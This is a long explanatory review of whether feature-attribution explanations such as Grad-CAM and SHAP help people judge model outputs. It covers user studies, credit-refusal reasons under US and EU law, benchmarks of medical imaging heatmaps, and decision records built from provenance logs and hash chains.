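By the last round of this 2021 experiment, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84% of the model's outputs on the husky and wolf task, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. The control in the last row, a map of the most eye-catching parts of the image, gave no benefit, so the gains on the first two tasks probably came from information about the model and not from closer attention to the pictures. None of the maps helped on the fox task.

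Colin and colleagues also computed deletion scores, but these did not predict which maps would be useful. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores.

### Judging whether an output is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw only this information, while others also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One heatmap method highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another, extremal perturbation, searches for the small set of pixels that maximises the score of the predicted class.

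The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. The classifier was right on only a third of these images because the researchers added many that it got wrong, including photographs they had subtly altered to fool it.

| Added to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object finder's heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
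| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

In a 2021 study, Grad-CAM made almost no difference to people's accuracy on ImageNet, while similar images helped significantly more. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar images or extremal perturbation than with only the model's label and confidence. In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, accuracy on ImageNet was again higher with similar images (77%) than with Grad-CAM (68%).

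Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs in their natural mix of easy and hard cases. People who saw the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time. Heatmaps, including the object finder's, added 2 to 4 percentage points, so at least some of the gain doesn't depend on knowing how the classifier reached its answer.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation in 19 studies with 50 online workers each. In one study, participants saw a bird photograph with a Grad-CAM map for the model's prediction, but not the name of the predicted species. They then said whether they thought the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

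Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a person accepts a share a of its right outputs and a share b of its wrong ones. The person's judgements are then correct with probability

p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

If a bird classifier is right 80% of the time, people who accept its predictions at the rates above would judge them correctly 64% of the time, compared with 80% if they accepted every prediction.

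If an explanation makes people more trusting, so that a and b both rise by d, accuracy changes by d·(2p − 1). With p = 0.8 and d = 0.1, accuracy rises by 6 points, although people are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. With the same d and p = 1/3, as in the image set of Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy falls by about 3 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, except with the object finder's heatmap. This may be why similar images lowered accuracy on the dog photographs in the table but gave the best result (82.9%) on dog photographs with the natural mix of right and wrong labels, where most labels were right. Experiments should therefore report separately how often people accepted right outputs and how often they accepted wrong ones.

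In another task, Kim and colleagues showed participants four possible predictions with a Grad-CAM map for each, again without names, and asked which one was correct. Guessing would give 25%. On birds, participants chose correctly 71% of the time when the model's own prediction was right, but only 26% when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, participants could identify its prediction 54% of the time. The maps gave participants some information about the model's choice, but did not help them find the right answer when the model was wrong.

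### Finding faults in a model or its data

In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, attributions helped some people notice a spurious feature but rarely led them to reject the model. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied the people most likely to use such tools at work. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model trained on census data, along with plots from one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and can show each curve directly.

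The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. This produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions, but only 4 of the 11 people questioned it. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a separate check of the averages, got the same pattern and concluded that nothing was wrong. The plot showed the model accurately, and the check repeated the error because it used the same faulty data.

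In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw normal plots of feature importance. The others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. One person with a rearranged SHAP plot wrote that the importance of college, full-time work and marriage "makes actual sense".

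Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. In the first study, many also overlooked that the plots had different scales, so they misjudged how much each feature contributed. SHAP users read the plots less accurately than users of the additive model and found the work more demanding. Neither study had participants work without a tool, so the results don't show whether people would have found fewer problems without SHAP.

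### Making decisions with a model's advice

In a 2023 trial published in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heatmaps keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who each diagnosed patients from nine case descriptions of acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one that was deliberately and systematically biased.

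According to a summary of the trial, Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), the standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent this harm. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't measure what the heatmaps added.

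*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study that separates the effect of an AI prediction from the effect of a saliency map. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with the prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added. The second increase amounts to about seven of 875 readings and was not statistically significant. It could also have come from looking at the scans again, since the surgeons saw the map last.

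People who see explanations can also become too willing to follow an AI's advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues tested more than 1,500 people. Those who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. People and AI together still did better than the AI alone. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement Bansal's group found to this general rise in acceptance.

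Some experiments can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used a mock-up algorithm that gave only correct advice. This makes p equal to 1 in the formula above, so anything that makes people follow the advice more often improves their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have had a different effect.

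Results for text are more encouraging. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation tested in one of them reliably improved people's ability to spot deceptive text. It also estimated that people who used explanations to get more out of the text itself could gain roughly 10% in spotting deceptive text and 15% in judging sentiment, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction.

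### Trust and satisfaction

People often like explanations that don't help them predict a model's output. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal's participants rated LIME above the other explanation methods, at 4.8 out of 7, although it had improved their accuracy by only 1 percentage point. A higher rating for a single explanation also didn't reliably indicate that the person would predict the output correctly. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

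Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 11 for high-risk ones such as driving. Participants answered after seeing how well they had done on the task. This suggests they would give up accuracy for explanations that rarely helped them catch errors, though they might have had other reasons for wanting explanations, such as being able to question a decision later.

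Several recent projects try to make SHAP easier to understand by adding plain language. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) uses an OpenAI language model to describe the scores in words suited to the user. Average clarity ratings rose from 1.55 for SHAP alone to 2.64 with a generic description and 3.28 with a tailored one. Participants with medical expertise could read the SHAP output without extra context and preferred something shorter. These ratings measure how clear the explanation seemed, so a fluent description could earn a high rating even if it misreported the scores. To show that the text is useful, researchers would have to test people's decisions, including cases where the model is wrong.

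*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) also focused on usability and satisfaction. Ten novices and ten experts produced and interpreted explanations from KernelSHAP and two other methods, either one after another or all together. The study can help improve an interface, but it had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show whether they improved anyone's judgement. Medical research has the same problem. The review of medical imaging describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and understandability, but a survey can't show whether Grad-CAM would make their diagnoses more accurate.

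### Possible reasons for weak results

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which regions of an image the model used, but not which features within them. When a map highlights a fox's ear, viewers can't tell whether the model responded to its shape, size or colour. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the two classes looked within the highlighted regions. Maps were less useful when the regions were more similar, and similarity was high for every method on the fox task.

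This evidence covers only three datasets, which also differed in other ways. For example, the fox classifier made many errors and may not have followed any rule that people could learn from 15 examples. The leaf results also show that location can be enough for classes that look alike, perhaps because people could see the difference themselves in the highlighted veins or edges. A direct test would be to add the missing description to the same fox maps and check whether predictions improve.

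Another explanation is that people accept wrong outputs when the maps look plausible. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. Such a map can still be faithful, because a classifier that mistakes one dog breed for another still bases its output on the dog. The high acceptance of wrong predictions in the study by Kim and colleagues fits this account, but the study had no group without heatmaps, so people might have accepted as many without them. The comparison by Bansal and colleagues is better evidence that explanations themselves increase acceptance. This account doesn't explain the fox result, because those participants were predicting the model's outputs, not judging whether the outputs were right.

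In other experiments, explanations may have had little to add. On dogs in their natural mix, a simple rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% was right 81% of the time, and people who saw confidence scores, with or without heatmaps, did worse. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in designing a trial with SHAP. People solved just under 70% of the cases, but simple models solved more than 95%, so the researchers limited their model to 73%. With the stronger model, people would have done best by following its advice almost every time. But the estimates for deceptive text and sentiment suggest that some tasks leave room for improvement.

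### When attributions helped

The largest gain came from Grad-CAM on pictures of huskies and wolves, where the classifier followed a simple rule that people didn't expect. Once the map highlighted the background, anyone could see the snow or grass and apply the rule to the next picture. Gains were smaller for the leaf classifier, whose rule was subtler.

Attributions have also worked better when people could read the features. A table shows each column's value beside its score, so the user can see both which columns influenced the output and what they contained. This may be why LIME helped on census data. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier studies in which attributions improved decisions about fake reviews, film-review sentiment and the risk of low blood oxygen predicted from medical records. But readable features are not always enough. In a 2020 study of house-price prediction, attributions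 helped only marginally and sometimes made people's estimates worse.

Users also need to know enough about the subject to check the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that laypeople improved on the classifier's ImageNet results because they knew the everyday objects in the pictures, but few could tell similar dog breeds apart. However, the biased model in the 2023 trial misled clinicians despite their expertise, so knowledge of the subject may not be enough when the heatmap gives no clear sign of the error.

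## Attributions in lending and medical imaging

A US lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, and attributions are one way to find those reasons when the model is complex. In hospitals, heatmaps are meant to show doctors which parts of a scan influenced a classifier's output.

### From Shapley values to reasons for a refusal

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

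A lender can get from Shapley values to such reasons as follows:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the credit score or the predicted risk of default.
2. Choose the baseline, usually a group of other applicants.
3. Compute the Shapley value of every feature for the refused applicant.
4. Add up the values of features that describe the same thing, such as three measures of card debt.
5. Keep the groups that counted against the applicant, sort them by size and take up to four.
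6. Replace each with a plain statement, such as "credit card balances too high compared with limits".

The grouping in step 4 can change the result. Three measures of card debt at −8 points each add up to −24, which puts card debt ahead of a single feature at −15. Listed separately, each measure would rank below that feature.

The commentary doesn't prescribe one way of selecting reasons, but it accepts two for credit scores. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. In a scoring system that simply adds up points for each factor, both methods give the same numbers as interventional Shapley values with the corresponding baseline:

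φᵢ = applicant's points for factor i − baseline group's average points for factor i

Suppose a lender computes

points = 700 + 5·(years of credit history) − (percentage of card limit used) − 30·(missed payments)

and approves anyone with at least 680. An applicant with four years of history, 60% of her limit used and one missed payment gets 630. The table compares her with two invented groups, whose average totals are 685 and 674.

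| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shapley value against just passed | Shapley value against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of history | 4 | 6 | 12 | −10 | −40 |
| Card limit used (%) | 60 | 30 | 50 | −30 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −15 | +6 |

If she is compared with applicants who barely passed, the main reasons for her rejection are her card use and the missed payment. If she is compared with all applicants, the main reason is her short credit history, and the missed payment counts in her favour because the average applicant has missed more payments. Her data and the model are the same in both cases, and the commentary accepts both comparisons.

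Lenders who draw the baseline from the model's training data may use neither group. They usually train credit models on data from people who received a loan, because only those borrowers have a record of repaying or defaulting. Such a baseline leaves out refused applicants and includes many borrowers who passed easily.

The interventional treatment of absent features fits the regulation better than the conditional one, because the lender must name factors it actually scored. A notice based on the conditional version could list an applicant's savings as a reason for denial even if the lender never scored them.

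An applicant can receive a correct reason for a refusal and still not know how to get approved. If this applicant reduced her card use to 30%, the average among applicants who narrowly passed, she would score 660 points and the lender would refuse her again. She would have to reduce it to 10%. Regulation B requires the lender to give the reasons for the refusal, but not to explain how to get approved.

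### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, worked with Stanford researchers to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. Its report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), first published in 2022, covers tools from seven companies, including H2O.ai, Fiddler and Zest AI. The researchers asked whether the tools produced the information lenders need to give reasons for refusals, check for discrimination and manage the risks of their models.

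In results from 2022 and 2023, some tools reliably identified features that drove a model's predictions, even when the model was complex. But no tool was best for every legal purpose, and a lender can't assume that whichever tool it picks will give trustworthy reasons. These results are still better than many of those for images, perhaps because credit models use named columns that a tool can vary one at a time.

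Identifying influential features was less useful for reducing discrimination. Removing the features a tool had linked to a disparity between groups did little to reduce it, probably because other features contained similar information. A workshop paper from the same study, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated searches through many alternative models improved measures of fairness. These searches compare the outcomes of whole models and don't depend on accurate attributions.

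### US guidance on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

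The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's list *Withdrawn Guidance*. It was one of 67 documents that the bureau withdrew together. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that nobody is entitled to rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if needed to reduce compliance burdens.

Withdrawing guidance doesn't amend a regulation, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons under Regulation B, but they no longer have the bureau's explicit statement of what this means for complex models. Another law firm's analysis, Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), notes that state regulators, plaintiffs and courts may already have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. It suggests that companies document how their policies follow the law itself. For a lender that uses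 SHAP, this could mean recording why it chose its baseline and how it checked the resulting reasons for accuracy.

### The European right to an explanation

The leading European judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

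An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose much more:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value;
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

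The Court of Justice held that people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show them which of their data the system used, so that they can give their view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

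Companies can't refuse all explanation by claiming a trade secret. They must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret.

A list of Shapley values alone would probably not meet this standard. A lay reader might not understand the comparison with a baseline, and the list doesn't show how a change in the data would have affected the result. In the points example, the applicant can't learn from the Shapley value of −30 for card use that she would have passed with card use of 10%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for nonlinear models, such scores may not even indicate the direction of the effect. A lender can answer the Court's suggested question by running the model again with different data.

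An attribution could still form part of the explanation by identifying the data that mattered most. It would have to be faithful, because the Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". Telling CK about equal weights did not explain how the company had reached the result that led to her refusal. The judgment doesn't mention SHAP or any other attribution method, so this assessment is an inference from its general requirements.

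The EU's AI Act separately gives people the right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision (*Article 86*, current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). The right applies only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

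It is unclear when people can use this right in practice. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. On a plain reading, Article 86 already applies, but people may be unable to use it against a lender until the classification rules apply. The Omnibus also exempts many systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly.

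Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. It therefore matters most when a loan officer makes the decision with help from a model, since the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case already covers fully automated decisions. An attribution can't show what role the model played in the officer's decision. It may explain why the model gave a low score, but the officer may have ignored the score or refused the loan because of a document that the model never received.

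The consumer organisation BEUC wants the article read broadly. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), its position paper, argues that the Court's interpretation of "meaningful" should carry over to the AI Act. The explanation should then let people recognise violations, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain about them. BEUC also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked. Courts don't have to follow this view, but if it prevails, attributions would cover even less of what an explanation has to contain.

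### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Researchers in medical imaging often judge a heatmap by how well it matches the area where a doctor sees disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), the largest such comparison for chest X-rays, tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on three convolutional networks and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung.

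Two radiologists outlined the findings on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three others marked the same images independently, which showed how closely human experts agree. The researchers turned each heatmap into a region by keeping only the pixels above a brightness threshold, then measured its overlap with the outline:

IoU = area shared by the two regions / area covered by at least one of them

IoU, or intersection over union, is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. The researchers also calculated a hit rate, the share of images in which the heatmap's highest-valued pixel fell inside the outline.

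In this 2022 study, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the network was more confident.

These results matter to a doctor who expects the heatmap to mark the disease. They don't show whether the heatmaps were faithful to the network, because the radiologists outlined the disease and not the pixels that the network used. Overlap with those outlines measures how well a heatmap locates the disease and how plausible it looks to a viewer who knows where the disease should be.

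A faithful heatmap can overlap poorly with an outline of the disease because the network relied on something else. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many patients in such data already have a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had probably learned to detect the drain. If so, a heatmap that highlighted the drain would be faithful and would let the hospital discover the problem, but it would overlap poorly with an outline of the collapsed lung.

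Overlap can also be low when the network uses the right part of the body. To recognise an enlarged heart, it may need only the heart's left and right edges. If the heatmap marks a quarter of the outlined heart and nothing outside it, the IoU is only 0.25. Conversely, a program trained to draw outlines could achieve a high IoU without using the classifier it was supposed to explain.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, had already tested localisation and dependence on the model separately. To test localisation, they compared eight methods with networks trained to locate disease. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the heatmaps scored between 0.024 and 0.224 for collapsed lungs, compared with 0.404 for the specialised network. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596.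 To test dependence on the model, the researchers randomised the classifiers' weights. Five of the eight methods failed this test for collapsed lungs, and two failed it for pneumonia. A hospital that needs to locate disease would do better with a network trained for that task.

In *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested more directly whether heatmaps follow predictions. They made small changes to chest X-rays and measured how well changes in the heatmap tracked changes in the prediction. When the prediction changed and the heatmap should have changed with it, the best correlation was only 0.25. They also lowered the AUC of a commercial prototype by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps. A doctor therefore can't conclude from a normal-looking heatmap that the prediction is sound, which fits the trial in which heatmaps failed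 to protect clinicians from a biased model. Because the changes to the X-rays were designed to fool the system, the results don't show how often heatmaps look normal alongside wrong predictions on ordinary scans.

### Who uses attributions in organisations

The main users of attributions may be the people who build the models, rather than the loan applicants and doctors on whom laws and medical studies focus. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Most of the deployed explanations served machine learning engineers, who used them to check and debug models. Few reached the people affected by the decisions. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were a popular way to compute it.

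The interviewees gave practical reasons for keeping explanations internal. Engineers often needed a specialist to judge whether an explanation made sense, attributions could reflect spurious correlations, and computing them took too long for some live services. The interviews were too few to establish how common each use was, and they predate the widespread use of large language models.

A larger survey suggests that the methods have since become routine in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulators, surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms that used AI, 81% used some explanation method, most often feature importance (72%) or SHAP (64%). Yet 34% of firms reported a complete understanding of the AI they used, and 46% reported only a partial understanding, largely because other companies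 had supplied the models.

These are the firms' own statements, and they show that attributions are widely used, but not that they work. The survey also doesn't show how many customers ever saw an explanation. If engineers are still the main users, the experiment by Kaur and colleagues is especially relevant, because the data scientists in it missed most of the planted problems.

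## Explanations built from records of inputs, permissions and approvals

An attribution method takes the model's input as given. If a bank's file lists savings that an applicant spent months ago, SHAP will attribute part of her score to those savings, and the result can be entirely faithful to the model. To find the mistake, someone has to know where the savings figure came from and how old it was. A record-based explanation can include both facts because it draws on what the system logged when it made the decision.

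### What a decision record contains

The table lists the main fields of a decision record. The entries in the last column are invented and continue the example of the applicant with a job and savings, whose score was 1.

| Field | What it shows | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the system acted | 14 March 2026, 10:42:05 |
| Actor | Which person or program acted, and for whom | Loan program, for branch 14 |
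| Input: job | The value and its source | 1, from a payroll statement dated 10 March 2026 |
| Input: savings | The value and its source | 1, from a customer file last updated on 30 June 2025 |
| Model version | Which model produced the output | Loan model 3 |
| Permission | What the actor was allowed to do | Read customer files and recommend loans, but not pay them out |
| Policy | Which rules were in force | Approve at a score of 1; use no account data older than 90 days |
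| Output | What the model computed | Score of 1 |
| Action | What the system did with the output | Recommended approval |
| Approver | Who accepted the action, and when | Officer 27, at 10:42:17 |
| Outcome | What happened in the end | Loan paid out on 15 March 2026 |

A bank employee could use these entries to explain the decision and check it against policy without looking inside the model. The program recommended the loan because the score met the required level, and an officer approved the recommendation 12 seconds later. The decision breached policy because the savings figure was 257 days old and the limit was 90.

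### From linked entries to sentences

A log is easier to use if it shows which entries depend on which. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard model for such links called PROV. It has three kinds of item:

- entities, such as the savings file, the score and the final decision;
- activities, such as scoring the application or approving the recommendation;
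- agents, meaning the people, organisations and programs responsible.

Activities use some entities and generate others. A derivation link connects an entity to the earlier one it came from, and other links connect entities and activities to the agents responsible for them. In the loan example, derivation links lead from the decision back to the score, then to the savings value, and then to the file of June 2025. The approval is linked to officer 27.

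Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, use such links to write explanations automatically. Legal or business specialists first list the explanations an organisation has to give, with a sample text for each. A data engineer then

1. designs templates for the entries and links that the system must log;
2. writes queries that find the facts each sentence needs;
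3. turns each sentence into a plan with gaps for those facts;
4. loads the templates, queries and plans into a separate program, which produces the explanations on request.

In one example from Huynh and colleagues, a query starts at the decision on a credit card application, follows the derivation links back through any number of steps, and collects every credit record it reaches. The sentence plan then fills in a sentence that begins "Your credit score was impacted by", followed for example by a salary and a late payment, each with its record number. For a bank employee, the program changes "your" to "their". Huynh and colleagues chose fixed sentence plans over generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise, and generative AI can produce false statements.

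But the word "impacted" can imply more than the links show. If the log links every input to the score, the query will also return records that the model received but ignored, such as a loan applicant's favourite colour, and the sentence would list them as influences.

In 2022, Huynh and colleagues tested the method on simulated versions of credit card assessment and the allocation of school places. Work on the school scenario took an estimated 3.2 working days for 12 sentences, or about two hours per sentence. The credit card scenario took 6.5 hours per sentence, which included some of the work of building the software. The researchers estimated these times from the dates of the first and last saved changes and the share of their time the engineers spent on the project. Three of the researchers did the work themselves, and the estimates exclude the time needed to connect the software to a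 real decision system.

This evaluation shows that the method is affordable, but not that applicants understand the explanations or can use them. Twelve staff from a credit agency and a school admissions team gave very positive feedback, which is evidence that they were satisfied. The engineers also had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because the log lacked a fact that a sentence needed. An organisation that discovers such a gap after launch can start logging the fact, but may be unable to recover it for past decisions.

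### What chained hashes can prove

A record is weak evidence if its owner can quietly edit it later. Hashes make such edits detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different string. In a chained log, each hash also covers the one before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Suppose entry 1 is the savings lookup, entry 2 is the score and entry 3 is the approval. The bank sends h₃ to an auditor the same day. An employee later changes the date of the savings file to 1 March 2026 to hide the breach of policy. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets a different h₁, which changes h₂ and h₃, so h₃ no longer matches the auditor's copy.

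*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that run on a person's own computer. Zhang's program, PunkGo, stores its hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs, level by level, until one hash remains. Proving that an entry is in the log takes only one neighbouring hash per level. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so the proof is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. With a simple chain, the checker would have to recompute every later hash.

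PunkGo prevents agents from editing the log, but someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang acknowledges that the system does not defend against this. An outsider can detect the change only if they kept an earlier copy of the top hash. Two outsiders also need to compare copies to tell whether the owner has shown them different versions of the log.

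Hashes protect whatever text the system wrote, true or false. "Savings: 1" gets a valid hash even if the applicant has no savings left. Hashes also can't reveal an event that the system never logged. If the officer discussed the case with a colleague in an unlogged phone call, the chain has no visible gap, because each hash refers only to the previous entry. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, cites work on AI agents in which Zhao and others make the same point, that a log written only by the party under audit cannot establish that nothing is missing.

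The risk of missing events depends partly on where the logging takes place. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) compares two arrangements. In disclosed capture, programmers write the logging into each application, so the log contains only what they thought to include. In observed capture, the operating system or platform records the data that flows through it, even if the applications don't log it. Observed capture misses less, but it can produce enormous, complicated logs, and it records nothing outside the platform. Neither arrangement captures what an employee was thinking unless the employee writes it down.

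### Reviewing the whole process

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that organisations should make the whole decision process open to review, not only the model. People choose a model's purpose, select its data, enter its inputs and act on its outputs. Many problems arise in these steps, where an explanation of the model can't reveal them. Such explanations may even distract from these problems, and they leave the people affected to understand and challenge a model they did not choose.

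The approach comes from English administrative law. When courts review a public body's decision, they usually ask whether the body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. Decision-makers must consider all relevant information, ignore irrelevant information and not rely on inaccurate facts. They may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. A reviewer with good records can check much of this without understanding the model. In the loan example, the reviewer could ask whether the savings file was too old to be accurate, and whether the officer, who gave approval in 12 seconds, really made the decision.

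Cobbe and colleagues don't propose applying these legal standards to private companies. They adopt the method of going through a process step by step, and they divide it into four stages, each with its own records:

- commissioning, which covers the definition of the problem, the impact assessment and any purchases from suppliers;
- model building, from data collection and preparation to training and testing;
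- decision-making, which covers deployment, use and the consequences of each decision;
- investigation, meaning audits and the disclosure of records to others.

They insist that records of use show what happened, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. A manual that requires officers to check the date of every file is no evidence that officer 27 did so.

Singh and colleagues extend the argument to decisions that depend on several organisations. A savings figure may reach the bank through a credit agency that received it from another bank, and each company sees only its own part of the chain. Decision provenance means recording, across all the companies involved, where data came from, how each system processed it and what followed from the result. Investigators can then trace a bad decision to a faulty source and identify the company responsible. If they trace it to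 a model, they still need other methods to examine that model, so Singh and colleagues say their proposal complements work on explaining models.

The claim that errors outside the model require evidence from outside it is convincing, but both papers are proposals, and neither tests whether reviewers with such records find more errors. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that an organisation can bury the important facts in too much material, deliberately or by accident. They recommend recording information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will review it.

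### What a record has to preserve

Brandes proposes a more exact standard for the record of a single decision. A record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things: explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, work through it again, and challenge it. If a decision can't be repeated exactly, the record has to explain why. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses:

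1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
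10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it?

The hypothetical loan record omits why the case needed a decision, what the approval does not establish, what it depends on, whether someone can repeat it and how to challenge it. A reader could easily take the approval as proof that the applicant has savings, when it shows only that an old file listed them.

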